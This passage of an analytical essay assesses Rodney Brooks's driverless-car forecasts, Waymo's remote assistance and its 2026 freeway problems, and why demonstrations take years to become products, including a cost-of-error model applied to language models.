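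A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event comes too soon, so it still counts as correct if the event never happens. Brooks's list can therefore show that he was too pessimistic but not that he was too optimistic, although he says he was slightly too optimistic overall. Only one of his car forecasts also has a latest date. He expected some major city to ban human drivers from a sizable area by 2031, and he now considers that forecast in grave danger of failing.

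He based that forecast on the expectation that cities would set aside lanes and districts for driverless cars, away from human drivers, much as driverless trains run on separate tracks. In 2023 he still thought that changing the roads would have brought the cars sooner. Brooks was right that service would begin in limited areas, but wrong that it would depend on keeping the cars apart from human drivers, since Waymo's cars drive in ordinary traffic on ordinary streets.

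His worst forecast was the one for 2032. In the 2021 interview he also said that a driverless taxi able to take people between any two points in San Francisco was more than ten years away. A little over three years later he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his 2032 date.

### Whether Waymo's cars are driverless

Brooks does not accept that he was wrong about 2032. He created a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that look like what he predicted but that companies achieved with hidden human help. He seems to have closed the 2032 forecast in this category, since the July list has seven car forecasts dated 2031 to 2045 and he counts only six as open.

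Brooks's reason is remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere advise a driverless vehicle when it requests help. He says Waymo relies on three groups of people. Customer agents answer passengers' calls. Remote staff can tell a car, for example, to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. Gig workers, paid about $20 a job, close doors passengers leave open. He says people believe the cars request help every few miles, but he cites no data and the companies do not publish the rate.

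Waymo describes the arrangement differently. Its spokesman Mark Lewis has said the onboard software always controls the vehicle and nobody can drive it remotely. In a confusing situation, the car sends the staff a request to choose among several possible paths.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how much the cars depend on this help. In a statement three days later, which Brooks quotes at length, Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests came in at once that answers were delayed, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service in the area and told the cars to pull over. It has since been giving them more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.

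Brooks concluded that Waymo had too few people on duty. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car asks for help once an hour and each answer takes half a minute, about eight people will be busy at any moment. If a blackout makes every car ask ten times an hour, the company needs more than eighty. Ordinary rare events affect one car at a time and average out over a fleet, but a blackout affects all the cars in an area at once.

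The meaning of "driverless" remains unsettled. Most people would apply the word to a car with nobody inside who is responsible for driving, and Brooks seems to have done so in 2018. In a post that January, he welcomed Waymo's unoccupied cars in Phoenix as something new, repeated a joke that they were the first "driverless driverless cars", and did not require that they operate without remote help. He now says he meant cars that needed no such help. This stricter standard also fits poorly with his second law of AI, which is that most successful AI deployments have a human somewhere in the loop.

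Brooks has a better defense in the forecast's original wording, which required arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points. After two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, he complained that the car chose where to collect him and rarely stopped at his house. On a ride in the summer of 2026, it left him somewhere else even after he spent more than 20 minutes on a call with customer support. A regular taxi would have taken him to his door. By the original wording, Waymo has come close to the 2032 forecast but not quite met it, regardless of its use of remote staff.

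Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether self-driving services make money, because the savings come from not paying a driver. One person who helps fifty cars costs far less than fifty drivers, so the savings depend on how many cars each person can look after.

### Karpathy and Dreyfus

Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer vision team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, reasons much as Brooks does. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that Carnegie Mellon had a truck driving itself in the 1980s. He recalled a flawless ride in one of Google's cars around 2014, which had made him think the product was close. He calls the work that follows a demonstration the "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has its first nine, and every further nine takes about the same work. He said his team got through two or three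 nines in his roughly five years at Tesla.

Brooks estimates that each nine of reliability takes ten years, whereas Karpathy says each takes a constant amount of work. If Karpathy is right, a company with more engineers and more data could add nines faster than one every ten years. Two or three nines in five years is already well ahead of Brooks's schedule. However, Karpathy shares Brooks's doubts about remote staff, and suggested that in some sense the companies have moved the driver out of sight.

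The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s until his death in 2017, attacked what he called the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that more of the same work will lead from an early success to the final goal. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon. Hubert's objection was more radical than Brooks and Karpathy's view that it takes a long time to get from a demonstration to a product. He argued that the method behind an early success might never reach the goal, and that researchers might have to start again with a different one, as Pomerleau did when he replaced ALVINN with RALPH.

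## Why did driverless service take decades longer, and does the same hold for other AI?

Twenty-five years passed between Navlab 5's drive and the first taxi service that let any customer ride in a car with nobody at the wheel. For much of that time, few people worked on the problem.

### From 1995 to 2026

PROMETHEUS ended after its Paris demonstration, and the American program lost its backing soon after the San Diego event of August 1997. Research continued on a smaller scale, much of it for armies, but neither Europe nor the United States had a comparable civilian program for automated cars on ordinary roads.

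DARPA, the US military's research agency, revived the field with prize contests. In March 2004 fifteen vehicles set out to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert with nobody aboard, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, got about 7 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar 132-mile course. Six teams completed the Urban Challenge in 2007.

Google hired engineers from the leading teams and started its own project in 2009. According to a speech published by Waymo (2019), Google's founders asked the engineers to build a car that could drive ten difficult 160 km (100-mile) routes around San Francisco, each without intervention, and they did it within about a year. Waymo dates its first fully autonomous ride on public roads to 2015, in Austin. It invited early riders in April 2017 and launched a public service in December 2018, at first mostly with trained staff at the wheel. In October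 2020 it opened driverless rides around Phoenix to everyone.

Long demonstration drives continued in the meantime. In 2015 the car parts maker Delphi sent an Audi about 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York and reported that the car had driven itself for 99 percent of the way. At the end of 2025 a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported driving 2,732 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, without an intervention. Both cars controlled speed as well as steering, but someone sat at the wheel throughout and was responsible for the driving. As with Navlab 5, a few thousand miles are too few to establish reliability, even without an intervention.

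### Driverless vehicles in late 2026

Several companies now run driverless taxis, including Baidu in China. Waymo, the largest in the United States, carries passengers in 15 metropolitan areas. It has 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

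California publishes the most detailed figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state between July and September, nearly half of them with no passenger. Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year, so at that rate Waymo accounts for roughly 0.04 percent of the state's traffic. Its share of taxi and ride-hailing trips in the areas it serves is far larger, and by that measure it is approaching large-scale service in a few cities.

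The state's data also show that Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about once every 200 miles. Brooks's argument about remote assistance did not include this figure. The count covers stops, so it may leave out advice to cars that kept moving.

Waymo reports 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries. In California it had 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest of the seven quarters with comparable data. That figure includes any contact, however slight, so it cannot be compared with the human rate of injury crashes.

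Freeways are the weak spot. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 and in June recalled nearly 4,000 cars after more than a dozen had driven into closed work zones (Miller 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). Freeway rides began to return at the end of July (Holt 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

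California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its driverless freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, though it still tests there with trained staff at the wheel (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo had no permanent fix when it recalled its whole fleet at the end of the month. A second recall on the same day covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already corrected with new software.

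Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora, a leading American developer, had driven 440,000 miles with its autonomous trucks by June 2026, and that the carrier Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500. Aurora's manufacturing partner aims to be building trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). The business is still tiny, and Aurora took in $2 million and lost $270 million in the second quarter, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026).

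### Four explanations of the delay

A shortage of money and staff may explain part of the delay. Two people built Navlab 5 for under $20,000. Google spent about $1.1 billion on its project between 2009 and 2015, a figure that came out in a later lawsuit, and Waymo borrowed $5 billion in September 2026 alone. The desert contests suggest that effort mattered a lot, since the best distance went from 7 miles to 132 in nineteen months with sensors that were mostly on sale before the first race. However, the lack of money may have been partly due to the difficulty of the problem, since the US Department of Transportation had turned to driver warnings for quicker results. PROMETHEUS also had a large budget, usually given as about €750 million, although it paid for much besides automated driving.

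Some of the sensors and methods that later driverless cars used were missing or limited in 1995. The US government deliberately degraded civilian GPS signals until May 2000, which is one reason Pomerleau and Jochem could use their GPS only to measure speed. The spinning 64-laser scanner that most finishers of the Urban Challenge carried appeared around 2007. Neural networks became much better than older methods at recognizing objects in photographs in 2012, whereas VaMP had found other cars largely by the dark patch underneath them. Waymo combines laser scanners, radar, cameras and detailed maps, so its cars owe little to the particular techniques of 1995. But Google completed its ten routes before the 2012 advance, so the new networks were not necessary for an impressive demonstration, and they probably mattered more for what came afterward.

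**Law and roads.** VaMoRs was not allowed to drive in traffic until 1992, and the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, required every moving vehicle to have a driver. The law was a smaller obstacle in the United States. Nevada passed a law on autonomous vehicles in 2011, and Arizona imposed few restrictions, yet for years no company had a driverless taxi service ready to open in either state. Regulators have mostly intervened after something went wrong. Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi service the following year. No one rebuilt roads for driverless cars, and Waymo operates on them as they are, though reliable electronic notice of every lane closure might have prevented some of the freeway incidents.

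The best evidence for the **long tail** explanation comes from the ten years between Google's routes and the opening in Phoenix. Google had money, good sensors and permission to test, and its cars could already drive 100 miles on difficult roads without help. By 2019 they had covered 16 million km on public roads and a thousand times as much in simulation. Google spent some of that decade on changes of plan, including a highway product it dropped, but most of the remaining work was on situations that the ten routes had not included.

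The freeway closures of 2026 show that failures can be very rare and still matter. Waymo's recall documents list eleven closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. At its summer pace, the California fleet alone covers about 14 million miles in forty days, so there was at most about one incident per 1.3 million miles (the rate per freeway mile must be higher). None caused a collision or an injury, but they were enough to shut down the freeway service. VaMP also failed at roadworks in 1995, but a person was there to steer. A driverless taxi that can't handle a situation on a city street can often stop, but stopping in a freeway lane is itself dangerous.

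The twenty-five years from 1995 to 2020 therefore divide into about nine with little work on the problem, six from the first desert race to Google's routes, and ten from those routes to public service. The full interval is a poor measure of how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a service, because it includes years when nobody was trying for lack of money and years when the necessary methods did not exist. Delays caused by the long tail and the law do belong in that measure. For someone making a forecast in 1995, though, the whole interval counts, since nobody could have promised that the funding would continue.

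### Supervised lane keeping as a product

One objection to Brooks is that he compares two different things. The cars of 1995 demonstrated supervised lane keeping, and a driverless taxi is a different product. On that view, the delay should be measured only up to when lane keeping went on sale.

Driver assistance went on sale quite soon. Mercedes trucks in Europe offered a camera-based lane-departure warning in 2000, and Nissan sold a car in Japan with lane-keeping assistance in 2001. Some histories list a Mitsubishi system in Japan as early as 1992. The Nissan system only helped with steering, and the driver had to keep holding the wheel. In 2017, General Motors introduced Super Cruise, which controls steering and speed on mapped highways while drivers watch the road with their hands off the wheel.

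| Demonstration | First sale or public service | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Navlab 5, 1995 | Lane-departure warning on trucks, 2000 | 5 |
| Navlab 5, 1995 | Lane-keeping assistance, 2001 | 6 |
| VaMoRs, 1987 | Lane-keeping assistance, 2001 | 14 |
| VaMP, 1995 | Hands-free highway driving under supervision, 2017 | 22 |
| Navlab 5 and VaMP, 1995 | Driverless taxi rides for the public, 2020 | 25 |
| Google's ten routes, about 2010 | Driverless taxi rides for the public, 2020 | 10 |

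The objection works well for Navlab 5, since Pomerleau and Jochem presented RALPH as an aid to drivers and a comparable aid reached buyers in about six years. It is weaker for VaMP, which also controlled speed, because the nearest equivalent took 22 years to reach buyers even though it still needed a supervising driver. These systems also take a long time to become common after they first go on sale. The European Union has required emergency lane-keeping systems in all new cars only since July 2024, and older cars without them will be on the road for many years.

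Waymo's history supports the claim that supervised and driverless driving are separate problems. In early 2013 Google lent employees with long commutes cars that drove themselves on highways, on condition that they watched the road. Cameras in the cars recorded people texting, putting on makeup and using a laptop. Google ended the test after a few weeks, when one driver fell asleep at 90 km/h. The system worked well enough that people stopped watching it, but it still needed them. The company decided to remove the driver altogether. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company called the idea of gradually turning driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, because Tesla is trying to do this.

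### Language models and other software

Programs that generate text have spread far faster than self-driving cars. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on that November. If mass adoption is measured by regular users, Brooks's figure of 20 years or more for software is wrong in this case. He could fairly answer that chatbots reached people through phones, networks and data centers that had taken decades to build.

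For chatbots, as for cars, the lag depends on the starting point. The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum demonstrated ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, in 1966. Chatbots reached the public 56 years after ELIZA, but about two and a half years after OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new methods can appear quickly while organizations take decades to change how they work, as factories did with electric motors. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, although it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Most of the growth in revenue came after that survey, so the share of hours is surely higher now, but the effect on output still seems modest. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two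 Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". This is consistent with slow reorganization, but it covers only the first few years and cannot show how long reorganization will take.

The cost of a mistake separates the fast cases from the slow ones better than the difference between software and hardware does. Suppose a system gets a task wrong with probability p, a correct result saves work worth g, and a person can check the result at cost c. Using the system pays when

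(1 − p)·g > c

If checking takes a tenth of the effort of doing the work, a system that fails half the time is still worth using. Without a check, each error costs some amount L, and when L is much larger than g the condition becomes roughly

p < g/L

Replacing a taxi driver might save about a dollar a mile. If a fatal crash costs $10 million, a driverless system can cause no more than one per 10 million miles to break even, and the public will reasonably demand a much lower rate. Lane keeping reached customers early because a driver checked it constantly. Drafting a letter with a chatbot is similar because the user can check the draft. An AI system that moves money or treats patients without review is closer to a driverless taxi, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest in such high-stakes uses.

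Many software errors are reversible, and a developer can run thousands of automatic tests overnight, while a car fleet needs hundreds of millions of miles to show that it is safe. These differences should shorten the long tail for tasks such as programming. But people tend to stop checking a system once it seems reliable, as the commuters of 2013 did with the car. A programmer who no longer reads the generated code has also stopped supervising, perhaps without deciding to.

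### The selection problem

Brooks chose self-driving cars as his example because they had taken so long, so they provide almost no evidence about the typical delay. Neural machine translation went from influential research papers in 2014 to Google Translate in 2016, and someone who generalized from that case alone would expect deployment within two years.

The bias arises even without deliberate choice, because slow technologies spend longer awaiting deployment. If researchers demonstrated new technologies at a steady rate, and half took 5 years to deploy and half took 40, the average lag would be 22.5 years. But at any given moment, 40 out of every 45 technologies still awaiting deployment (89 percent) would be slow ones, and the average lag among all those waiting would be about 36 years. Anyone who draws examples from technologies that are not yet deployed will therefore overestimate the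 delay. Histories of successful products have the opposite bias, because they omit technologies that researchers demonstrated but nobody deployed.
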